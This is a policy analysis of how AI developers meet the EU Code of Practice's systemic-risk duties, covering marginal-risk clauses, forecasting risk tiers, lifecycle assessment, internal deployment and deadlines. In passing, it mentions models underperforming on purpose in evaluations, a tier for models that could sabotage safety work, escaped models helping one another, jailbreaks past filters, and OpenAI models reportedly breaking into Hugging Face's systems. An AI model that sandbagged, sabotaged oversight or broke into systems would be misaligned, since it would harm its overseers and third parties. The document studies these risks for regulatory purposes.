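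Clauses this broad were new. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic adopted the broader wording in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks with some form of the clause in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. This timing is consistent with the worry that companies copy one another's standards, though it doesn't prove that they did.

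Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use the comparison differently from the companies in the table. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Microsoft considers what its model adds to available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon asks whether its model offers material help beyond existing research and tools. All three consider what else is available in every assessment, so a model could drop below a threshold, without changing, because a rival released something similar. This fits poorly with Measure 4.1, which requires Signatories to define tiers by model capabilities, although "other suitable metrics" might allow Microsoft and Amazon, the two Signatories among them, to use this approach.

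### How risks combine

The argument for marginal-risk clauses starts from a limit on what one careful company can do. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a model without safeguards, a second company that refuses the same request sends the criminal elsewhere and protects nobody. The company still spends money on the safeguards, faces delays and loses customers to less careful rivals. Williams and colleagues accept that this reasoning is intuitively sensible, but object that it depends on conditions that often don't hold.

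Much of the disagreement is about how the risks from different models combine. If every attacker finds and uses the model with the weakest safeguards, total risk equals the risk from that model, and a company that weakens its safeguards to the same level adds no risk. If each model brings a separate chance of disaster, the chances accumulate. Williams and colleagues give the example of loss of control, where a 1% chance from one model could double with two. If the chances are independent, the exact figures are 1.99% for two models (1 − 0.99²) and about 4.9% for five. Escaped models might also help one another, which would raise the total further. Harms to ordinary users accumulate too, because each additional unsafe product exposes more people to bad medical advice or to replies that encourage suicide.

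The argument for marginal-risk clauses is strongest for misuse, but even there it holds only if attackers know that the riskier model exists, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely. A criminal may already have an account with a well-known model but never have heard of an obscure open one, or may lack the hardware to run it.

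Companies would also have to assess a competitor's model and safeguards, though they struggle to assess their own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. It would be even less certain about a rival's model, because developers keep some safeguards confidential and outsiders can't infer them all from a model's behaviour. Companies would have a commercial incentive, too, to conclude that a rival is careless.

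The clauses can also reinforce one another, because each company can cite the others. If one developer lowers its safeguards, a second can cite the first to justify lowering its own, and a third can cite both. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it cites limits this, but the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. Anthropic's clause had no such promise. Risk can also build up gradually. If five companies in turn each raised total risk by 10%, it would end up about 60% higher.

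Few other industries reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to relax a safety measure because a competitor has had more deaths. European transport regulation does use a comparative test, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art, but that test makes good existing practice the minimum. Courts may not accept the reasoning either. If a worker contracts mesothelioma after jobs at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it, some jurisdictions hold every mine liable even though no single mine's precautions would have saved him. An AI company that recognised a risk, built a safeguard and then removed it would also struggle to call the harm unforeseeable.

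### What the AI Office told Signatories

The Code's one marginal-risk rule, in Commitment 6 on security, exempts any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because nobody gains by stealing a model worse than a free one. Google DeepMind's clause is broader because it covers models that are merely similar to others and compares them with "publicly available" models, which could include models that are sold through an interface but whose weights are secret.

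Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, has no such exemption. The GovAI brief describes it as unclear whether companies may compare themselves with competitors when they set safety mitigations, even though one of its five writers, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. The text supports both answers. The drafters wrote an exemption into the next commitment but not this one, which suggests that they didn't want it here. But Measure 3.1 encourages companies to study the capabilities of other models on the market, and companies must judge the risks "stemming from" their model, which could mean only the risks the model adds.

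At the fourth meeting of the Signatories' taskforce, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office stressed that companies should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This is according to *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The AI Office didn't tell companies to delete the clauses, and the summary doesn't define "exceptional" or "appropriate".

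It is also a little uncertain what the clauses permit. In that summary, they concern a company that might change its safety approach because competitors deploy capable but possibly unsafe models. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a company that might advance its models' capabilities for the same reason. These are different decisions, and a clause could allow either or both. A remark at a taskforce meeting is probably not formal guidance, but it comes from the body that enforces the Act, so a Signatory would be rash to ignore it.

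OpenAI's April 2025 clause comes closest to meeting the AI Office's two conditions, because it already requires confirmation, public notice and a minimum level of safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 clause described an exceptional situation but contained weaker safeguards. The Microsoft and Amazon clauses fit badly because they make the comparison part of every assessment instead of reserving it for exceptional situations.

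Measure 4.1 probably also requires the company to justify a marginal-risk clause and apply the safety margin to it, because the clause is part of how the company decides that a risk is acceptable. Suppose a competitor of the invented company advertises a model that completed the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and sells it without identity checks. The invented company would like to drop its own checks. But the interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 26% to 88%, so the result doesn't establish that the competitor's model has reached tier 1. That would take at least nine successes in ten attempts at the same standard. The company would also need to know how the competitor ran the test and what other safeguards it has in place.

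## Forecasting when a model will reach the next risk tier

Every Signatory needs at least one tier that its models haven't reached. Point 2(c) of Measure 1.1 requires it to estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier that its existing models have reached. It must do this for each risk that has tiers, so it will need at least four estimates.

The sensible reading of the wording is that the company estimates when it will reach the next tier up. Read literally, the wording requires almost nothing, because a model slightly better than one that has just reached tier 1 already exceeds tier 1. METR seems to have chosen the sensible reading, since the matching section of its example Framework is titled "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". The relevant date is when the company has the model, which may be weeks or months before it sells it. The launch date would be too late for safeguards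 that must be ready before release, such as protection of the weights.

The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution over dates. The company must justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. It only has to estimate what it can "reasonably foresee". The recitals of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also say that information about future developments is subject to change, so the forecast doesn't commit the company to a timeline.

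### The data behind an estimate

To forecast when a model will reach the next tier, a company needs to know how close its current models are to it. Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, helps with this. Signatories must carry out "appropriate" monitoring to check whether a risk is still acceptable, but they need only use "best efforts" to gather information for their timeline estimates. In ordinary legal usage, "best efforts" means trying seriously without guaranteeing success, so a company with poor data could still comply if it could show how it had looked for better data.

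Monitoring improves a forecast mainly by correcting its starting point. Suppose a company's testers find that a model completes a simulated attack three times in ten. After release, researchers in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws, use a better tool and get the model to succeed six times in ten. The next tier is closer than the company thought, although the model hasn't changed. Other methods in Measure 3.5 include watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than a reference model, the company must also give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that they can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

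At the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the AI Office presented the analysis of real-world use as a complement to testing before release, according to CADE. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* predicts that the burden of continuous monitoring will fall hardest on small providers, because they rarely have a team for it. The Code allows them to ask the AI Office for support. But usage data describe models already on the market. To estimate when an unfinished model will reach the next risk tier, a company needs its own training plans and a view of general trends. Measure 3.1 suggests forecasting algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data availability and energy use.

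### Forecasting together

Point 2(c) also allows companies to take into account surveys, aggregate forecasts and other estimates that they produce with other providers. The Signatories' taskforce discussed this at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view, which they could update regularly and use in risk assessments. Research organisations presented their forecasting approaches, and participants expected further work on the methods. CADE doesn't give a formula for combining the estimates or mention any competition-law or confidentiality objections. Its summary of the July meeting doesn't mention aggregate forecasts, so the idea may not have advanced far by then.

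Both concerns are real, although nobody raised them in March. A company's estimate of when it will have a much stronger model is close to a product roadmap. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restricts exchanges of commercially sensitive information between competitors, and plans for future products are among the most sensitive. The Code's recitals encourage companies to share information about systemic risk, but only with protection for sensitive information and in compliance with Union law. The obvious solution is for an intermediary, such as a research organisation, to collect the estimates in confidence and return only a combined figure.

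With so few companies, even a combined figure can reveal a lot about each company's forecast. Suppose three companies expect to reach a tier in 6, 12 and 18 months, and the intermediary reports the average, 12. The company that answered 6 can work out that the other two average 15 months, so it knows it is well ahead of their average. If there were only two companies, each could calculate the other's answer. A broad band such as "within one to two years" would reveal less but also be less useful for planning.

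The companies would also have to forecast a common milestone, perhaps a standard simulated attack on a defended network. Each defines its own tiers, so averaging the dates on which they reach their next tiers would mean little. They would have to decide whether to forecast when the typical company reaches the milestone or when the first one does. If six companies each had an independent 20% chance of reaching it within a year, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one would. The real figure would probably be lower, because companies use similar methods and tend to advance together.

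A combined estimate can inform a company's estimate but can't replace it, because point 2(c) covers the company's own models. Companies should probably write down their own estimates before they see the combined one. If they all adjust to the same date and their models reach the next tier before then, they will all be unprepared at once.

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's recent models provide an interval for testing such an estimate. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability, as a precaution, and on 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a "High" model is roughly one that makes cyberattacks much easier to scale, and a "Critical" model is one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems by itself. The interval was 208 days, or just under seven months.

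Even that figure may be too long. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI said on 7 August it couldn't rule out the higher level. Under a safety margin like the one in Measure 4.1, the company would probably have to treat the tier as reached from that date, which shortens the interval to 183 days. All these dates mark OpenAI's judgements, and the capability itself must have appeared earlier.

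To make a useful forecast in February, OpenAI would have needed a trend and an estimate of how far away the next tier was. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a trend in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The report measured cyber tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them, and found that the length of tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. If the next tier requires tasks *k* times as long as today's and the doubling time is *D*, the wait is *D* × log₂ *k*. At the eight-month rate, a fourfold gap would take two doublings, or about 16 months.

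OpenAI's definition of "Critical" doesn't include a task length, so the gaps and probabilities in this table are invented. The count starts on 5 February 2026.

| Tasks at the next tier are | Probability of that gap | Arrival if length doubles every 8 months | Arrival if length doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 25% | October 2026 | July 2026 |
| Four times as long | 50% | June 2027 | December 2026 |
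| Eight times as long | 25% | February 2028 | May 2027 |

With a doubling time of eight months, the estimate would run from October 2026 to February 2028, with June 2027 the most likely date. The actual date, 1 September 2026, is before that range. In May 2026, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at under five months and found that the newest models were ahead even of that trend. Rounding to five months moves the range to between July 2026 and May 2027, which includes the actual date, and makes the most likely date six months earlier. When the institute published its new figure, the earliest date in the revised range was only about two months away.

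A careful forecaster in February would have allowed for an acceleration. Giving the two doubling times equal weight produces a 12.5% chance of reaching the tier by 1 September 2026, 50% by the end of the year and 87.5% by the end of June 2027. The Framework entry could include those three figures, the assumptions behind them and the evidence that would change them, such as a new measurement of the trend or a model that completes much longer tasks than expected. With this estimate, September would still have looked unlikely, but OpenAI would have had a reason to prepare for it.

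The calculation also assumes that a tier is a point on a smooth scale, which is doubtful. Breaking into a well-defended system may depend on several skills that are of little use separately, so a model could cross the threshold suddenly when it acquires the last of them. A model could also handle ever longer tasks but stay below the threshold because it lacks one skill that the tier requires.

### How well experts forecast AI progress

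Expert forecasts of AI progress have a poor record, and most of the errors have been underestimates. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters had expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and it scored 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge and, slightly, on video recognition. But they overestimated progress on resistance to images designed to fool a model, so AI does not always advance faster than people expect.

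The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 and checked the early results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). In July 2025, an AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and subject experts had given 8.6%.

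*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a biosecurity study by the same institute, relates more directly to risk tiers. The institute asked experts when an AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and most expected this after 2030. Later testing suggested that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it. If so, the experts misjudged what AI could already do as well as what it would be able to do later, and monitoring and better tests can correct errors about current abilities.

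Companies should forecast more accurately than these panels over periods of a few months, because they know their computing budgets, their training schedules and the early results of unfinished models. There is little public evidence on whether they do. Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to tiers. A model may excel at a virology test without making an attacker much more dangerous. Models would then reach a tier based on real attacks later than the scores suggest.

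The Framework could gradually provide the missing evidence. Each update needs a changelog, a version number and a date, so the AI Office will build up a record of each company's estimates that it can compare with events. Measure 4.1 requires the safety margin for accepting a risk to reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". That rule doesn't cover timeline forecasts, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a company's last three estimates all predicted dates that were too late, it should make the next one earlier.

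### Preparing in time

Companies make the estimate so that the mitigations for the next tier are ready before a model reaches it. Suppose a company needs 12 months to protect its weights against state attackers. On the mixed estimate above, there is a 50% chance the model arrives first, even if work starts on the day of the forecast. With a doubling time of eight months, that chance appears to be only 25%. A company that planned for June 2027, the most likely date on that trend, could have waited until June 2026 to begin and would have finished nine months after 1 September. A company should therefore schedule its slowest safeguards based on the early end of the range.

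A company that expects the next tier too early spends money on safeguards it doesn't yet need, while one that expects it too late can end up with a model it isn't allowed to use. Measure 4.2 applies even before a risk becomes unacceptable, once the company can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. The company must then act before it proceeds, if necessary by withholding or restricting the model. So if the company follows the rule, an estimate that is too late should lead to a delay. Reuters reported such a delay in August, when OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.

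An inaccurate estimate doesn't by itself breach the Code, which requires Signatories to give reasons for their estimates but doesn't require the estimates to be accurate. A Signatory that leaves its estimate unchanged when the evidence changes is in a weaker position, because Measure 1.3 requires it to keep its Framework up to date. A Signatory that had relied on the eight-month trend would have had good reason to revise its estimate in May 2026.

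The AI Office can also check the estimate against the company's Model Reports, which describe how its more advanced models may differ from its current ones. If a February report described plans for a model that could attack defended networks by August, but the Framework forecast that tier for mid-2027, the company would have to explain the difference. The AI Office can demand the underlying data under Article 91 of the Act, and Mondaq notes that such requests must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An honest forecast that proved wrong would hardly count as misleading, but an answer that omitted the company's own projections of a much earlier date could.

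## Applying the Framework over a model's life

A forecast gives a company a rough date for when a model will reach the next tier. To find out whether a model has reached that tier, and to act on the result, the company has to apply its Framework from the start of training until it retires the model. Measure 1.2 divides this work into continuous assessment and a full process that the company must complete at certain points.

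### Continuous assessment

The company runs lighter evaluations at the trigger points in its Framework. It also monitors the model after release and takes account of serious incidents at every stage. If any of these raises concerns, the company must widen or deepen its assessment or go straight to the full process. It must also adjust its safeguards in response to what it learns.

The evaluations are lighter because they needn't meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under those standards, a company must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, minimise the risk that the model underperforms on purpose, and normally bring in independent outside evaluators. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most such tests. A lighter evaluation can be a script that runs overnight,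 which makes frequent testing practical. But a model often looks weaker than it is when its abilities haven't been fully drawn out, so low scores call for some caution.

Companies can define trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power a model uses to answer, or its affordances (the tools and permissions it has). METR's example Framework includes tests before the company gives more teams access to the model, gives the model new tools or lets it run significant internal operations.

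### The full process and the decision to proceed

The full process has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks from the model.
2. Analyse each one.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using the tiers and safety margin in the Framework.
4. If they aren't, add mitigations and start again from step 1.

The company needn't repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The full process is compulsory:

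- before the company places the model on the market;
- before customers receive a deliberate change that is big enough to require a new version of the Model Report;
- whenever the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because the model has new tools, people use it differently, or it or a similar model was involved in a near miss;
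- at least every six months for the company's most capable models on the market, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, or can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must first take steps to make them acceptable and keep them so. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations and assess the risks again. Withholding, restricting, withdrawing and recalling all concern the market. The equivalent for a model in training is a pause, which the measure doesn't mention but the word "development" implies.

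The company makes this judgement itself. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval, and the AI Office normally sees the reasoning only in the Model Report.

### One model from training to upgrade

Suppose the company with the invented cyber tiers builds a new model called Larch. A model reaches tier 1 when it completes a simulated attack in at least half its attempts, and tier 2 when it does the same against a defended network.

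| Stage | What the company must do | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 120 days | Protect the weights against criminal groups, in case Larch reaches tier 1; run the attack test at each trigger point | Test results and key decisions, available to the AI Office on request |
| End of training | Run the test again; Larch succeeds in 12 of 30 attempts | The tier decision and the reasons for continuing, also on request |
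| Internal use by 400 engineers | Test before granting access and tools; judge that the risks of this use are acceptable | Internal notes; later, an account of the use in the Model Report |
| Release | Complete the full process, with outside evaluators | Model Report, sent to the AI Office |
| First months on the market | Monitor Larch and follow up incidents | Monitoring data and any incident reports |
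| Upgrade in month four | Complete the full process before customers get the upgrade | Updated Model Report with a changelog |

Twelve successes in 30 is a rate of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%, which includes the 50% threshold. The company therefore has to treat Larch as a tier 1 model under the safety margin in its Framework.

Before release, outside evaluators find a jailbreak that gets past Larch's filters in a fifth of attempts. The company judges the cyber risk unacceptable, retrains the filters and begins a second round. It can reuse its analysis of biological risk if the new filters don't affect that analysis, but it has to repeat the cyber tests. This time the jailbreak fails in all 200 attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.8%, and the company has to explain in its Model Report why such a rate would be acceptable.

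In month four the company wants to let Larch use more computing power per answer. A lighter test shows that the upgraded model can sometimes beat the defended network, and the full process confirms a success rate of 4 in 30. The upper end of the interval is about 31%. Adding the extra 15 points for outsiders' better tools gives 46%, which is still under the tier 2 threshold, so the company may release the upgrade with its tier 1 safeguards.

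The company must keep its descriptions of the evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. It needn't store its notes on key decisions in one place, but it must be able to compile them if the AI Office asks.

### The company's choice of trigger points

A company chooses its own trigger points, and its choice can leave long stretches of training without a test. Suppose Larch trains for 120 days at a steady 10^24 operations a day, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. If the company tests at 10^25 operations and at each doubling after that, the tests fall on days 10, 20, 40 and 80, and the longest gap is 40 days. If it tests at each fourfold increase instead, the tests fall on days 10 and 40, and the last 80 days, which use two-thirds of the total compute, pass without a test. Training compute is one of the Code's examples of a basis for trigger points, so either schedule appears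 to be allowed.

The Code limits this freedom by requiring trigger points to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The company would find it difficult to justify in its Framework an 80-day gap for a model that might cross a tier in that time, and adding a test every two weeks would take few extra resources. But the Code sets no minimum frequency, so the AI Office would have to argue each case.

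The AI Office has some means of doing so. According to Mondaq, it may evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act if a company's answers to its information requests are insufficient. By late November 2026 it was also seeking expert input on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. If the term means evaluators who work inside a company, they could observe a model between trigger points. Guidance could also set a minimum frequency. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs urged the AI Office to keep supplementing the Code with guidance as the technology develops.

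### Use inside the company before release

Companies often use their models for months before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects these examples and cites an estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

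Using a model internally can do harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

The Code applies to models that a company is using internally before release. Measure 4.2 covers "development" and "use", and the glossary's definition of use includes the Signatory's own. But the full process is required only before release or when certain conditions are met, and most of those conditions assume that a Model Report exists or that the model is already on the market. Monitoring under Measure 3.5 also begins only at release. So a company could seemingly let thousands of employees use a powerful model for half a year,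 relying only on lighter tests.

Measure 4.1 narrows this gap, at least on paper. A company that judges whether a risk is acceptable must take into account the information from risk identification and analysis, the first two steps of the full process. The company can probably still approve internal use without doing most of the full process, although a strict reading of the measure would prevent this. The strict reading would leave the express requirement of a full process before release with little purpose, and the recitals let companies match their scrutiny to the risk at each stage. In practice, a company will probably rely on lighter tests and its last full assessment of an older model. That is sensible if the new model is only slightly better, but not if it is the most capable the company has built.

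A company can close the gap in its own Framework. METR's example Framework has a tier for models that could sabotage the company's safety-critical work. Before staff may use such a model, the imaginary developer must monitor the model's reasoning automatically, give it as few permissions as possible and regularly scan code and training data for sabotage. The developer must also announce that a model has reached this tier, even if it never releases the model. The Code doesn't require any of these specific measures.

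Pistillo distinguishes the duties that apply before a model's release from the question of whether the AI Act covers models that a company never releases. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models "on the market", and its definition of such models excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development done before placing on the market or putting into service. On a simple reading, the Act does not cover a model that never leaves the company.

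The argument for coverage depends on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting into service includes supply for the provider's own use in the Union, and a model that writes code for employees is normally part of such a system. The recital exempts some purely internal processes, but according to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", although he treats the question as open.

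Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but can't extend its articles. It is also unclear what "in the Union" requires of a company that develops its models in California and has a small office in Dublin. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this exemption is narrow and excludes product-oriented research, so a model that helps build the next commercial model would probably not qualify.

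If the recital 97 argument is right, giving a model to staff in the Union as part of an internal system would itself place the model on the market. The company would then have to complete the full process in Measure 1.2 and send a Model Report before its engineers started work. The Code doesn't seem to be written for this case. It lists use and release separately, and it requires the Model Report to describe how the model "has been used", even though the report is due by release. A Signatory can reasonably follow the Code's sequence for now, but it risks finding out later that the model was legally released months earlier than it thought.

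### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code requires less work for a model that is no more dangerous than one already known to be safe. The company compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for the reduced work on CBRN but not on cyber offence.

The company first needs a safe reference model. This model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed the Code's full process and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know the model well. The Code assumes this for the company's own models and for any model whose weights and other necessary information it has, so a competitor's closed model will rarely qualify. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. Because of the date rule, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro,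 which the drafters named in 2025 as examples of the most advanced models, can serve as references without having gone through the Code's process.

The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard small gains that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no known difference, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, that could materially increase the risk.

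A company that meets these conditions doesn't have to appoint independent external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company also doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months. The Code still requires the full process before release. METR's example goes a little further than the Code by letting the company run only lighter evaluations to confirm that the model stays within known limits. Appendix 3 doesn't expressly allow this, so a Signatory would have to justify it as proportionate.

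The relief mainly suits small, cheap versions of existing models, because a new flagship will almost always beat its predecessor on some benchmark. Even for a smaller model, the comparison needs a large test. Suppose Larch answers 60% of a 200-question hacking benchmark correctly and a smaller version, Larch Mini, answers 58%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 points worse to 8 points better, so Mini could easily be the stronger model. With 2,000 questions and the same scores, the interval would run from 5 points worse to 1 point better. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to account for such uncertainty, so the 200-question result is a poor basis for relief.

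Small gains could also add up. Once Mini has passed the full process and the AI Office has its Model Report, Mini can become the reference for its successor. If each of five successors scores two points higher than the model before it, and the company calls each gain negligible, the fifth scores ten points above the original reference. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this, but the Code doesn't require it.

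If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference for the models that relied on it or to complete all the steps skipped for those models. They can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the new evidence also shows that their own risks are unacceptable, in which case Measure 4.2 applies.

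## Deadlines, notification, publication and updates

A company has only a few weeks to write the first version of its Framework, which it then applies for as long as it has models. The timetable starts with Article 52(1) of the Act, which requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the condition for systemic risk or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notice must include information showing that the condition is or will be met. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, also allows the Commission to designate a model that a provider has failed to notify as having systemic risk.

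Providers usually know before the end of training that a model will cross the threshold, because they plan training carefully and allocate computing power in advance (Recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). If a company allocates the computing power 30 days before it starts a training run of 10^24 operations a day, it must notify the Commission at least 16 days before training starts.

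Samwald and colleagues then require the company to confirm the Framework within four weeks of that notice or at least two weeks before it releases the model, whichever comes first. In the example, the four weeks end on day 12 of training, two days after the model passes 10^25 operations. The Framework is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. Within five business days of confirmation, the company must give the AI Office access to the full text.

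### Two releases compared

In spring 2027 a company is training its first large model and expects it to stay just below the threshold. On 1 March it decides to train the model for longer and realises that this will take it over the threshold. It uses the full two weeks allowed and notifies the Commission on 15 March. The table compares a release on 20 April with one on 20 July, ignoring public holidays.

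| Step | Rule | Release on 20 April 2027 | Release on 20 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning of the crossing | 15 March | 15 March |
| Confirm the Framework | Four weeks after the notice or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier | 6 April | 12 April |
| Give the AI Office access to it | Five business days after confirmation | 13 April | 19 April |
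| Provide the Model Report | By release | 20 April | 20 July |
| Provide the Model Report after a permitted delay | Up to 15 business days later | 11 May | 10 August |
| Finish the first routine Framework assessment | 12 months after release | 20 April 2028 | 20 July 2028 |

For the April release, the company must write and approve a Framework within 36 days of its decision. Delaying the release until July gives it only six more days, because the four weeks from the notice end on 12 April whatever the release date. The two deadlines coincide for a release on 26 April. If the company confirms its Framework on 12 April, it meets the four-week deadline but can't release the model before 26 April.

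The later release gives the AI Office much more time with the Framework. If the company takes all the time it is allowed, the AI Office sees the Framework seven days before an April release and 92 days before a July one. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the document in either case, but a week would hardly be enough for it to read the text, ask about a weak acceptance criterion and get an answer.

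The rules give companies a small incentive to notify late. If the company notified the Commission on 1 March, its Framework would be due on 29 March. If it waited until 3 May, it would break Article 52, but the four-week deadline would move to 31 May. If the model were released in July, nothing else in the Code would force the company to finish the Framework sooner.

A company that uses its notice to dispute the classification still has to keep track of the same deadlines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the systemic-risk duties stop applying when the company learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold. The FAQ doesn't mention any pause while the Commission decides, so a company that argued its case on 15 March and lost in June would have missed the April deadline unless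 it had written the Framework anyway.

The release date can be uncertain. The same FAQ counts a model as placed on the market when its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. If the company's European support staff began answering customers with the model on 5 April, the Framework would have been due on 22 March, one week after the notice. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but it will base its enforcement on them.

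Most of these deadlines matter only once, because a company that already has a Framework doesn't need a new one for its next model. It has therefore met the confirmation deadlines in advance, but it still needs to check that the existing text fits the new model. If that model might reach the Framework's highest tier, it makes sense to add another tier before the same dates, although the Code doesn't expressly say so.

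During the grace period that ended on 2 August 2026, the AI Office regarded Signatories that didn't implement every commitment immediately as acting in good faith. Even now, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". A company that missed a deadline by a few days would probably have to explain itself in such a dialogue before facing more formal action.

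### What the AI Office sees

The AI Office is entitled to an unredacted Framework. A company may remove from its Model Reports whatever national security laws require it to remove, but Measure 1.4 has no such exception for the Framework. An American company whose cyber tiers drew on classified threat information would have to describe the tiers without that information. That should be possible, because most of the Framework's contents are high-level descriptions.

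The Framework also lacks the grace period available for Model Reports. If the AI Office believes that a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, as long as it immediately sends an interim version. That version must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and describe any material change the model makes to the wider risk landscape.

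Article 78 of the Act governs what the authorities may do with these documents, and the Code confirms that it covers everything companies send under the safety chapter. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists what the authorities should protect: intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, public and national security, the integrity of legal proceedings and classified information, and the effective implementation of the Act. Because of the last item, a regulator could refuse to release a document that would compromise an investigation. Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so it covered the earliest Frameworks, which companies had to submit a year before the Commission could fine anyone.

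Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be candid, because its timeline estimates are commercially sensitive and a list of the weaknesses in its filters would help attackers. But outsiders can't check a Framework unless the company publishes something.

### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2, a Signatory publishes a summary of its Framework "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may leave out anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards, and it must protect sensitive commercial information. The measure sets no deadline. OpenAI published its summary on 28 May 2026, nearly ten months after the duties began to apply.

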